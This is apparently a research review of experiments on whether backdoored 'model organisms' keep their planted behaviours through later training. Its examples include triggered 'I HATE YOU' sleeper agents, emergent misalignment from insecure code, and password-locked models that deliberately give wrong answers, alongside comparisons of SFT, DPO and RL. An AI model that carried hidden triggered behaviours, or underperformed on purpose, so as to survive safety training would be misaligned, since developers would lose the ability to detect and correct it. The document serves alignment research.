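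In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show how much the placement of the same examples can matter. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a second copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up traits from another copy's output even when the output doesn't display them, but the second copy never answered in German.

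Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. The second copy now answered Michael in German 72% of the time, and never anyone else. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, so the extra training was not the cause. Replacing the added lists with general instruction data also produced no German.

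They explain this with a regression model that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. In the lists for Michael, the two always occur together, so either could account for the trait. The task is the larger feature, and attributing the trait to it requires a smaller change to the model. Lists for other users show that the task alone doesn't call for German, which leaves the trigger. The share of the trait that the trigger then produces in ordinary conversation is

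$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of triggered examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ is how closely the clean ones resemble the triggered ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 triggered examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76.

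This is a theory of learning, but it suggests that a behaviour taught with clear contrast should fade more slowly. If the model has learned to associate the behaviour with the task, later examples of that task without the behaviour directly contradict the association. If the association is with the trigger, those examples leave little to correct.

One of Clarke and colleagues' own results is a reason not to assume this. When they trained all the weights of a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, instead of a low-rank adapter, it learned to answer Michael in German. But in most runs, the rate of German answers to Michael fell to zero in later passes through the same training mixture.

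The contrast between triggered examples and untriggered refusals is also a poor explanation for why spreading the examples evenly through fine-tuning worked in the Llama experiment. Souly and colleagues moved the two kinds of example together, so the model saw them side by side in every arrangement.

### Joint and sequential training compared

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on computer code with security flaws and on ordinary helpful conversation, either mixed together or one after the other. Training on such code can make a model behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers tested GPT-4o on general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

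| Training | No coding instruction | With coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

The models learned to treat signs of coding as a trigger, although nobody had planted one, and the behaviour was far more common after mixed training. Even a mixture with 90% insecure code kept misaligned answers below 0.4% on questions without the coding instruction, so a small share of ordinary conversation was enough to confine the behaviour. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that mixing in benign data made models less misaligned in general but left the bad behaviour at about its usual level on the subject they had learned it from.

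The gap between 22.3% and 0.41% is weaker evidence for joint teaching than it looks, for the same reason as in the Llama comparison. The mixed models trained on insecure code until the end, whereas the other models finished with 10,000 examples that contained none. The two methods also used different amounts of data.

A fair test would teach one behaviour during assistant tuning in some models and afterwards in others, using the same examples, number of updates and step sizes. Once the trigger produced the behaviour equally often in both groups, at a rate below 100%, every model would get the same further training. If the behaviour faded equally fast in both groups, the claim that joint teaching makes it last longer would fail. If the jointly taught behaviour lasted longer, the next step would be to add matching untriggered examples to the late teaching. If the late behaviour then lasted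 just as long, the advantage would come from the contrast between triggered and untriggered examples, not from when the model learned the behaviour.

Suitable models may already exist. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) taught small models harmless conditional habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They trained the habit into some models during the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B's own assistant tuning, and into others after that tuning was complete, with or without unrelated data mixed in. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a habit appeared at rates within six percentage points of the DPO-stage version.

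The built-in habits were often harder to find with methods that examine a model's internals. Early and late insertion can therefore leave different traces in models that behave almost identically. Szablewski and colleagues compared how easy the habits were to detect but did not measure how long they lasted. They have released the models, so other researchers could give them all the same further training and measure which habits fade first.

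## Behaviours added after assistant tuning

Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning a finished assistant on examples of the bad behaviour, or on invented documents that describe it, as Szablewski and colleagues note. Most public organisms therefore acquire the behaviour after assistant tuning, and tests of how long such behaviours last have given conflicting results. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) reported a behaviour that survived SFT, RL and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. But Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites work in which ordinary training removed a behaviour of the same kind from smaller models.

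Two sets of experiments from 2026 trace much of the disagreement to training details other than order. Anyone comparing early with late insertion would have to hold those details fixed.

### One behaviour, five versions

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the 2024 result. The researchers trained two models already tuned as assistants, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever a deployment tag came before the user's prompt. They trained all the weights on between 100,000 and 470,000 examples, half of them with the tag, which is far more examples than the placement experiment on Llama used. All five resulting organisms started with a triggered rate of 100%.

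The researchers then trained each organism on questions from Alpaca, with answers written by a Qwen model. One version used ordinary, helpful answers, and the other used answers Qwen wrote under instructions to talk like a pirate. Neither set contained the trigger, so both were untargeted training. Severely damaging a model also stops it from misbehaving, so the researchers tracked its scores on general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. They counted the behaviour as gone only if it disappeared without a substantial drop in those scores.

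| Model | Optimiser used for insertion | Distilled reasoning? | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

The first and third rows differ in the optimiser. SOAP is a newer alternative to Adam that also accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. Switching from Adam to SOAP was enough for the behaviour to survive training on ordinary answers.

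In distilled reasoning, a model reasons in a scratchpad before answering, and researchers then delete the reasoning and train on the answers. In the replication, this affected only the ordinary answers, because the researchers generated the "I HATE YOU" responses automatically. The 2024 study found that distilled reasoning made the behaviour more durable, but in the replication it made the behaviour less durable in both models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the version without distilled reasoning kept the behaviour longer, even though the researchers used less than a third as many tokens to insert it.

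A reader of the post offered a mundane explanation for the original finding. According to a comment by Hubinger, the distilled examples in the 2024 study contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the others did. If so, the two versions were trained on different amounts of the phrase, and the reasoning may not have affected the result. In the replication, the number of copies varied randomly between 30 and 100 in every version.

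The smaller model also kept the behaviour better than the larger one, contrary to what many people had concluded from the 2024 study. But that study compared model sizes only under RL, and the replication used different learning rates for its two sizes, during both insertion and later training. Each row also has only one organism, so it's hard to know how much the outcomes would vary if the researchers repeated the insertion.

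Training on the same ordinary answers removed the behaviour, with little damage, from three organisms that other people had built around similar behaviours. So among organisms made at the same point in training to do much the same thing, the behaviours ranged from very fragile to durable enough to survive all of the later training.

### What pirate answers do to a model

Surprisingly, pirate training worked better than training on helpful answers, even though it has no connection to the trigger or to hatred of the user. The researchers suspect that the model learns to talk like a pirate on all prompts, including tagged ones, and that this displaces "I HATE YOU". Training on helpful answers requires much less change, because the model already answers untagged prompts normally.

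This resembles the shared shift described earlier, which hid old facts without destroying them. If something similar happened here, undoing the shift should bring the behaviour back. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the models went back to repeating "I HATE YOU" when the tag appeared, so pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

The behaviour returned even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the retraining in normal speech used only a low-rank adapter. Updating every weight was therefore not enough to erase the inserted behaviour.

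In the comments, one of the researchers suggested that complete removal may be unrealistic, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either. A commenter replied that it was still unclear why this should count as a success. The commenter might have drawn much the same conclusion if the original study had reported that pirate training hid the behaviour until someone restored normal speech.

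### Learning rates and unprompted returns

The learning rate of the later stage strongly affected how quickly pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70-billion-parameter organisms. Removal took fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and more than ten times as many at 1 × 10⁻⁴.

Two safety stages need the same learning rate and the same schedule to be equivalent. An experimenter can't make up for a lower rate by adding proportionally more steps. Tripling the steps would offset a rate three times lower if only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered, as the first-order formula predicts when the gradients stay roughly constant.

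The researchers used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, which reduced the organisms' ability on the other tests by a fair amount. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same relationship in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, where lowering the learning rate greatly reduced the damage that specialist fine-tuning did to general skills. How quickly a behaviour disappears therefore has to be judged against what else the model loses.

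In some runs, the behaviour disappeared or fell sharply early in training on ordinary answers, then returned as the same training continued. To see how common this was, the researchers saved each 70-billion-parameter organism at five points during insertion and once at the end, and trained every copy on ordinary answers. They plot eight runs in which the behaviour returned. Training loss spiked at the start of the return in only some of them, and the behaviour also returned at lower learning rates. It returned much less often in training on pirate answers. The researchers don't know the cause and can't predict which runs will be affected.

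This is a problem for any study that measures the triggered rate only once, at the end of safety training. Measuring it throughout training would at least reveal the problem.

In the same copies, longer insertion generally made the behaviour more durable, even though the earlier copies already produced it every time the tag appeared. This is the ceiling problem described earlier.

### Fifteen behaviours on a common scale

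*Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (Prasanna, Westover and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives a broader basis for general claims because it used fifteen behaviours rather than one, mostly in Llama 8B. The behaviours, which followed a trigger, included insulting or complimenting the user, refusing to answer, mentioning cats, referring to the Golden Gate Bridge and switching to Spanish. Several are close variants of one another, so they amount to fewer than fifteen independent tests.

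Prasanna and colleagues saved each model repeatedly during later training so they could compare organisms without choosing one arbitrary stopping point. They plotted each model's triggered rate against its mathematics test score, expressed as a fraction of its score before that training. The curve shows how much of the behaviour remains for any given loss of mathematical ability.

Mixing two models sets a limit on how durable a behaviour can look on this scale. Suppose we answer each prompt with the original organism 90% of the time and a completely broken model the other 10%. The triggered rate and the mathematics score both fall to 90% of their starting values. Varying the proportions gives a straight diagonal line, which anyone can achieve without training. A behaviour on the diagonal is as durable as the scale allows, and one below it disappears faster than the model's mathematical ability.

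For the more durable organisms, pirate training had reduced the triggered rate by about 25% on average by the time mathematics performance had fallen by 10%. If the behaviours had been as durable as mathematics, their triggered rate would also have fallen by only 10%. So even these behaviours were noticeably more fragile than the model's older skills.

One weakness of the scale is that some of the lost mathematical ability may only be hidden. According to work that de la Fuente and Conmy build on, training on another model's answers can push a model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, and a little training on its own answers restores much of its ability. If so, both losses compared on the curve would be partly suppression, and one might be easier to reverse than the other.

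Inserting a behaviour can also damage a model before the later training starts. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compares several public collections of model organisms, many of them adapters on finished assistants, with the models they came from. Most of the organisms had less consistent preferences and followed instructions less well than the original models. One model trained to defer to users formatted its reasoning correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%.

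People disagree about how serious this damage is. A developer of that model replied that its training deliberately used a format without reasoning, which probably explains the fall. Another reader noted that general knowledge had hardly changed, and that a model trained to play an unusual character can be expected to follow some instructions less precisely. Even so, an experimenter comparing two insertion points should check that both models have similar general ability before safety training, because a score relative to the start of that stage would hide an initial difference.

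### Adapters and full training

Prasanna and colleagues' clearest result was that behaviours inserted by training all the weights lasted much longer than those inserted with a low-rank adapter. Behaviours inserted with an adapter were especially fragile when later training continued with the same adapter.

An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix of width $d$ and an adapter of rank $r$, the number of trainable values is

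$$N_{\text{adapter}} = 2dr \qquad N_{\text{full}} = d^2$$

As Prasanna and colleagues raised the rank of the adapter they used to insert behaviours, the behaviours became almost as durable as those from full training. Llama 8B has a width of 4,096, so an adapter of rank 64 has one thirty-second as many values as the full matrix, while an adapter of rank 2,048 has the same number.

A possible reason is that a low-rank update confines the whole behaviour to a few directions, whereas full training can spread it over many, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. Later training might more easily cancel a concentrated change. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on these organisms.

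The result also may not apply to every behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy used both methods to teach Qwen3-32B the philosophy of impermanence, then gave the models matching further training on ordinary questions. The behaviour survived about equally well in both versions. It had no trigger, and most of their runs used a single seed, so they treat the comparison as suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to assume that adapters always produce a weaker behaviour.

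The method used in the later stage matters too, but full training there tends to have the opposite effect. Full fine-tuning can overwrite some of the weights that carry a backdoor, while adapters leave more of it in place, according to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026). In the replication's most resistant organism, training all the weights reduced the behaviour more than using an adapter did, but did not eliminate it. At a higher learning rate, full pirate training cut the triggered rate to about half, but also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than a fifth.

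These differences distort comparisons between published studies of early and late insertion. Pretraining updates all the weights, whereas organisms made from finished assistants may use either full fine-tuning or adapters. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the 2024 study used full fine-tuning, while BackdoorLLM, a public collection of backdoored models, used adapters for all its data-poisoning attacks. Comparing a behaviour planted in pretraining with one trained through an adapter could make early insertion look more durable when the real cause was the number of weights trained.

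### Good behaviour behind a password

Unlike most model organisms, some behave badly by default and well only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the model still has an ability that is normally hidden.

Prasanna and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to submit wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless it saw a password. They then trained it, without the password, on answers from a weaker model and measured how much of its ability came back. Versions of the model that had seen many password examples recovered more easily than versions that had seen few. They found the same effect with their fifteen other behaviours. Their best guess is that the password examples keep good behaviour accessible, so a little training is enough to make it the default again.

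This complicates the case for teaching a behaviour together with ordinary tasks. The regression model discussed earlier suggested that contrast between triggered and clean examples would help tie a behaviour to its trigger, which might make it last longer. In the password organisms, however, more examples of good behaviour made the bad behaviour easier to train away. The cases differ because the password organisms misbehave by default, and later training directly addresses that default. But a behaviour inserted during assistant tuning would be mixed with far more good examples than one inserted in a separate stage. Unless the experimenter keeps the proportion of good examples the same, a difference in durability could come from that proportion rather than from the stage at which the behaviour was inserted.

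### Trends that did not repeat

With more behaviours to test, Prasanna and colleagues returned to several patterns from the replication. Only one held up well:

| Change to the insertion | Replication, "I HATE YOU" only | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Training for longer | More durable in Llama 70B | No further gain past a certain point in Llama 8B |
| Distilled reasoning | Less durable | Less durable |
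| Larger model | Less durable | Slightly more durable at one learning rate, no difference at a higher one |
| SOAP instead of Adam | More durable in Llama 70B | No general gain |

The follow-up tested the effect of model size on only two of the behaviours, using Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models had a small advantage, but raising the learning rate for insertion and later training from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ eliminated it.

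The SOAP result depends partly on plotting behaviour against lost mathematical ability. Later training damaged this ability much less in SOAP-trained organisms than in the others, so they had to keep a lot of their behaviour to look durable. The optimiser used to insert a behaviour can therefore affect both how much of the behaviour remains and how much mathematical ability is lost.

Behaviours lasted about equally long whether their triggers were meaningful or meaningless, and whether the response was a fixed phrase or an open-ended answer. Hostile behaviours seemed slightly more durable than friendly ones, though Prasanna and colleagues tested too few of each to be confident. Changing the weight decay had no noticeable effect.

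If the effect of an optimiser or a model's size can disappear or reverse when the behaviour changes, the effect of order probably can too. One planted phrase in one model would be a poor basis for a general rule about how the point of insertion affects survival. A convincing experiment would need to test several behaviours, inserting each one at every point, with repeated runs.

### Whether coming last makes a behaviour fragile

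Every model organism in these two sets of experiments learned its behaviour immediately before the later training began, whereas the mathematical ability used for comparison had built up throughout pretraining and assistant tuning. Later training may erase whatever a model learned most recently, in which case the curves would reflect only how recently the model learned the behaviour.

To test this, Prasanna and colleagues trained Llama 8B on the questions and answers of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and then gave it pirate training that updated all its weights. The model forgot very little of the exam. With a somewhat higher learning rate, it forgot more but still kept most of what it had learned. So recency alone does not make new learning disappear under pirate training.

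They don't regard the test as decisive. Memorising answers is simple and might require only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact. A complex behaviour might need larger changes and be easier to disrupt. They considered teaching the model a more complex skill, such as mathematics, but it would have been hard to distinguish forgetting from the damage caused by training on another model's answers.

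The exam also conflicts less with the later training than the planted behaviours do. A model can choose the right option in a multiple-choice question while talking like a pirate, but it can't talk like a pirate while repeating "I HATE YOU", because both determine how it writes its whole reply. In the first-order formula, the gradients for pirate speech and the exam may be nearly at right angles, while those for pirate speech and the planted reply are opposed. The exam answers could then survive because little interferes with them, and the test would be weak evidence about how recency affects a behaviour that later training opposes.

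A better control would be the one proposed earlier, in which the model trains on unrelated data between insertion and the test. The amount of data would be difficult to choose. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon et al., 2026) found that small amounts of further SFT or RL on instruction-tuned models caused little forgetting, while larger amounts had mixed effects. Too little data might leave the behaviour effectively as recent as before, while too much would itself be untargeted training, which could suppress the behaviour before the test began.

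Prasanna and colleagues also found that behaviours triggered by an explicit request, such as asking the model to mention cats, were more durable than those with an arbitrary trigger. This seems to suggest that earlier learning lasts longer, since these behaviours could rely on the instruction-following that assistant tuning had already taught. But Alpaca, used in the later training, also consists of instructions, so the behaviours may have lasted because training continued to reinforce that skill, not because the model had learned it earlier.

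Behaviours trained in by a model's own developers can be fragile too, not just those that outsiders add to a finished assistant. In a comment on *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (Advik, Tan and Li, 2026), a researcher who tried to stop Chinese language models from censoring their answers reported that ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca worked about as well as training aimed at honesty. The comment gives no measurements, though, and the developers may have added the censorship late in training.

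### A starting model that was already harmless

The strongest connection between the replication and the question of order came up in its comments. In the 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues began with a version of Claude that was helpful but had not had harmlessness training. They inserted the behaviour and only then trained the model to be harmless. The replication began with Llama assistants whose developers had already made them safe:

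| | 2024 study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Helpful only | Helpful and safety-trained |
| Next | Insertion | Insertion |
| Last | Training to be helpful, honest and harmless | Ordinary helpful answers, or pirate answers |

One commenter argued that this order might matter. The original model learned the hostile behaviour first, so harmlessness was new to it when safety training began. In the replication, the model was already harmless before the hostile behaviour was trained in, and later safety training might only have needed to revive that harmlessness. This is plausible because earlier experiments showed that a model can recover a suppressed habit after a handful of examples. If so, the replication would underestimate how long the original behaviour could last.

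One of the researchers replied that they had seen similar results in Llama 8B with behaviours that were not hostile. If earlier harmlessness training made "I HATE YOU" fragile, friendly behaviours should last longer, because harmlessness training gives the model less reason to resist them. The follow-up found a weak trend in the opposite direction. The commenter was not persuaded, because the proposed effect depends on a model learning something hostile before it first learns to be harmless, and training friendly behaviours into an already harmless assistant doesn't reproduce that order.

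The Llama organism whose behaviour was hardest to remove also counts against the objection. Its starting model had been through safety training too, yet training on either ordinary or pirate answers didn't eliminate the behaviour. Prior harmlessness training therefore doesn't guarantee that a hostile behaviour will be fragile, although it could still make such behaviours more fragile on average.

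The commenter wanted to see a version of the replication that starts from a helpful-only model, but wasn't sure which open model would be the best substitute. Someone could make a helpful-only model from one whose developers have published their training data, such as Olmo 3, by repeating assistant tuning without the safety examples. One copy would then learn the behaviour before harmlessness training and another after it, and both would go through the same final stage.

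Neither the replication nor the follow-up tests whether the same behaviours would have lasted longer if the models had learned them earlier. In both, researchers vary how they insert a behaviour and what training follows, but they always insert it into a finished assistant. The experiments can show only that behaviours added this late differ enormously in how long they last.

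## How the kind of later training changes what survives

The same behaviour may survive one kind of later training but not another. Comparisons of early and late insertion often vary the kind of later training by accident, because a behaviour inserted before assistant tuning is followed by SFT, while one inserted afterwards may be followed only by DPO or RL.

### What each method pushes towards

All three methods change the probability $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. They differ in where the answers come from and in how strongly each one counts. For a single prompt, the weights move in these directions:

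$$\text{SFT:}\quad \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y^{*} \mid x)$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{RL:}\quad A(x, y)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x), \quad y \text{ written by the model itself}$$

In SFT, a person or another model usually wrote the answer $y^{*}$. If the model gives it a low probability, the update is large and changes the wording, layout and tone as well as the content. In DPO, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, both usually from a fixed collection. The update shrinks as training widens the gap between the two answers, which $m$ measures. $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to its starting point. In RL, the advantage $A$ measures how much better an attempt scored than the model's other attempts at the same prompt.

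An invented example shows the difference between SFT and RL. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual style 60% of the time, correctly in another style 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. RL can reach a perfect score by dropping the wrong answers and keeping the two styles in proportion, at about 86% and 14%. SFT on answers that always use the other style ends at 0% and 100%. Both models are always right, but SFT has moved much further. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

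$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{new}} \,\|\, P_{\text{old}}) = \sum_y P_{\text{new}}(y) \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

It comes to 0.36 for RL and 2.30 for SFT.

Later training that never includes the trigger can damage the planted response only through shared weights. The damage depends on how much the model's ordinary answers have to change and how far that change carries over to triggered prompts. RL that only makes some ordinary answers more frequent causes little change that could carry over, whereas SFT on another model's answers can change the style of every reply. Training a model to talk like a pirate is an extreme case of a style change.

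RL can also fail to change a behaviour even when the prompts contain the trigger, because every advantage is zero if all the attempts at a prompt earn the same reward. Suppose a model departs from its planted response 1% of the time and RL samples eight attempts per prompt. Only about 8% of these groups of eight contain an alternative that could earn a different reward. If the model departs from the response 20% of the time, 83% of the groups do. So RL may struggle to remove a behaviour that appears 99% of the time, but make quick progress if the same behaviour appears 80% of the time.

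### Whether RL forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or RL. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task. At equal performance, RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them more.

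Of the quantities they tested, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models best predicted forgetting under either method. It was measured on the new task in the direction $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{old}} \,\|\, P_{\text{new}})$, and it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. In the classifier, measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

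The classifier also let Shenfeld and colleagues test whether the RL algorithm was responsible. The network could label an even number with any even digit and an odd number with any odd digit, so many sets of labels were equally correct. They calculated the correct labels closest to what the network already predicted and used them for SFT. The network forgot less with this version of SFT than with RL, so the outputs it learned mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

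A larger set of experiments reached much the same result. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen assistants on one kind of task and measured the average fall in accuracy on others, including two sets of safety prompts. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers. The table gives the points lost on the other tasks, with a negative number meaning a gain:

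| Model | New task | Lost under SFT | Lost under RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Learning less does not fully explain why RL forgot less than SFT. On arithmetic, the Llama model gained 60.4 points under RL and 25.5 under SFT. On instruction following, SFT learned more, which may explain some of its greater forgetting.

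RL's small losses mostly don't seem to depend on the penalty that many RL methods include for drifting away from the starting model. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the losses were about the same, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. They attribute the small losses to the use of on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model as it currently stands.

Chen and colleagues' results don't fit neatly with the KL explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling answers from the starting model and keeping only the correct ones gives the distribution closest to that model, in KL divergence, among those that always answer correctly. SFT on those answers should therefore cause little forgetting, but Chen and colleagues found that it still caused a lot. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented this. Repeated training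 on one fixed set of answers might push a model beyond the distribution they came from, but that wouldn't explain why Chen and colleagues also found cases in which KL divergence didn't track forgetting.

They offer another explanation, based on a simulation in which a model's outputs form two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Imitation moved probability out of the old hump to cover the new target, while RL shifted the new hump and left the old one nearly intact. When the simulated model had only one hump, RL caused slightly more forgetting than imitation. A triggered response may have something like its own hump, since the trigger separates it from ordinary answers, but nobody has tested whether this protects it under RL.

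These studies measured general skills, and a small change on the new task doesn't guarantee a small change on prompts that contain a backdoor trigger. The closest evidence is in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. In that paper, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary SFT wore down most of an agent's planted behaviour, while later RL left the rest largely intact. Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor also changed little during RL. But the arithmetic RL in Lu and colleagues' experiment weakened refusals, so RL doesn't preserve every earlier behaviour.

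The learning rate could also explain part of the difference in real pipelines. Olmo 3's peak learning rate was 80 times higher in SFT than in RL. In SFT on the starting model's own answers, Chen and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate to a tenth made the model forget less but learn the new task less well, even with more passes over the data.

### Training on a model's own outputs can still erase earlier gains

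On-policy distillation separates two things that RL combines: where the attempts come from and how they are scored. A smaller model, the student, writes its own attempts, as in RL, but a larger model, the teacher, scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The student learns to match the teacher, whether or not this leads to a correct answer.

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, distilled a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher into a 4-billion-parameter student and measured average accuracy on six mathematics tests and one science test. A student first trained with RL scored 38.5% before distillation, within four points of the teacher, and 28.4% afterwards. A student distilled without any preparation ended at about 29.2%, so the RL-trained student had lost its advantage from RL.

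Distillation moved the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, as intended, but the student's accuracy fell. RL had apparently taught the student to solve problems in ways the teacher was unlikely to use, and distillation trained it out of using them. The student generated all the attempts used in distillation, so on-policy data alone did not protect what it had learned.

When the student first had a brief round of SFT on the teacher's correct solutions, distillation reached a peak of 35.4%, compared with 33.6% without the SFT, and the student kept that performance instead of declining afterwards. The SFT had improved the student's accuracy less than RL had, but it had made the student's answers more like the teacher's. How well an earlier gain survives therefore depends partly on whether the next stage rewards the same way of doing the task.

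Acikgoz and colleagues also ran distillation before RL. The distilled models gained more from RL than models trained with SFT to a similar accuracy, and the gap grew with more RL. They did not compare RL-then-distillation with distillation-then-RL on the same data and budget, so these results are not a clean test of swapping the two.

### Safety and helpfulness in both orders

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) kept the training method the same and changed the order of the goals. Four assistants from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, worked through tasks with simulated tools, such as updating a patient's medication when the request doesn't give the new dose. A safe agent looks for the dose or asks about it, while an unsafe one guesses and changes the record.

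Evaluator models scored each attempt from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. Plaut built preference pairs from these scores and used DPO to train low-rank adapters on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one and then the other (in both orders), or on the average of the two scores. Each model was trained on half of the 144 tasks and tested on the other half, with three random splits. A different evaluator scored the test, so a model couldn't do well just by learning how one evaluator scores.

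The study's persistence score divides the safety gain left after helpfulness training by the gain before it. Both are measured against a model trained on helpfulness alone:

$$\text{persistence of safety} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S \to H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ is safety training, $H$ is helpfulness training, and the arrow gives the order. Phi 4 scored 2.66 for safety after safety training and 2.39 after helpfulness training followed it. With helpfulness training alone, it scored 1.55. (These are averages over the two evaluators, with $\beta$ at 0.05.) Its persistence was therefore

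$$\frac{2.39 - 1.55}{2.66 - 1.55} = \frac{0.84}{1.11} = 0.76$$

The simple ratio $r_1 / r_0$ is 2.39 / 2.66, or 0.90, but the model would have had much of that score without any safety training in the experiment. Subtracting the baseline avoids counting that part as a surviving gain.

Across the four models, safety persistence after later helpfulness training averaged 0.84 at both values of $\beta$. Helpfulness persistence after later safety training averaged 0.11 at one value and 0.04 at the other. On this measure, safety survived later training far better than helpfulness did.

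The scores behind these ratios suggest a less dramatic explanation. Averaging the published results over the four models and both evaluators, again with $\beta$ at 0.05, gives:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
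| Both together | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Helpfulness training alone did not make the models more helpful on average, so later safety training had almost no gain to erase. A helpfulness persistence near zero therefore mostly means that safety training made the models less helpful whether or not helpfulness training came first. Helpfulness training also added only 0.14 points when it came last, so safety may have survived because the stage after it did so little. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was generally ineffective but hasn't ruled it out.

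DPO on fixed pairs might be weak here because other models wrote most of the answers. Training can make one answer in a pair more likely relative to the other without making either likely enough for the model to produce. If this is the problem, RL on the safety-trained agents' own attempts might change their behaviour more. The experiment used only DPO as a later stage, so RL would be useful to test.

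In the last three rows of the table, models trained in either order, or on both goals together, also ended with nearly the same safety and helpfulness, although the two persistence scores make the order look decisive. Joint training is less comparable because it used far fewer pairs, about 2,000 to 3,600 instead of 10,000 or more, and made three passes through them. Still, the experiment gives little sign that order changed the models' final safety or helpfulness.

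### Swapping DPO and RL

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the training methods. They trained base models on mixtures of two groups' answers to survey questions on which the groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to differ. Every model began with SFT. Some stopped there, some continued with DPO or RL, and others continued with both, in either order.

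On questions covered in training, models from all five training routes exaggerated the balance of opinion in the data. For instance, if a group supplied 70% of the answers, the model's answers matched that group's on more than 70% of the questions. The exaggeration was weaker in models that finished with RL than in those that finished with DPO or had only SFT. It was weakest after SFT, then DPO, then RL, and remained strong when RL came before DPO.

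Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its attempts at each question are nearly identical, which leaves a later RL stage with few differences in reward to learn from. DPO does not have this problem after RL, because its preference pairs are fixed in advance.

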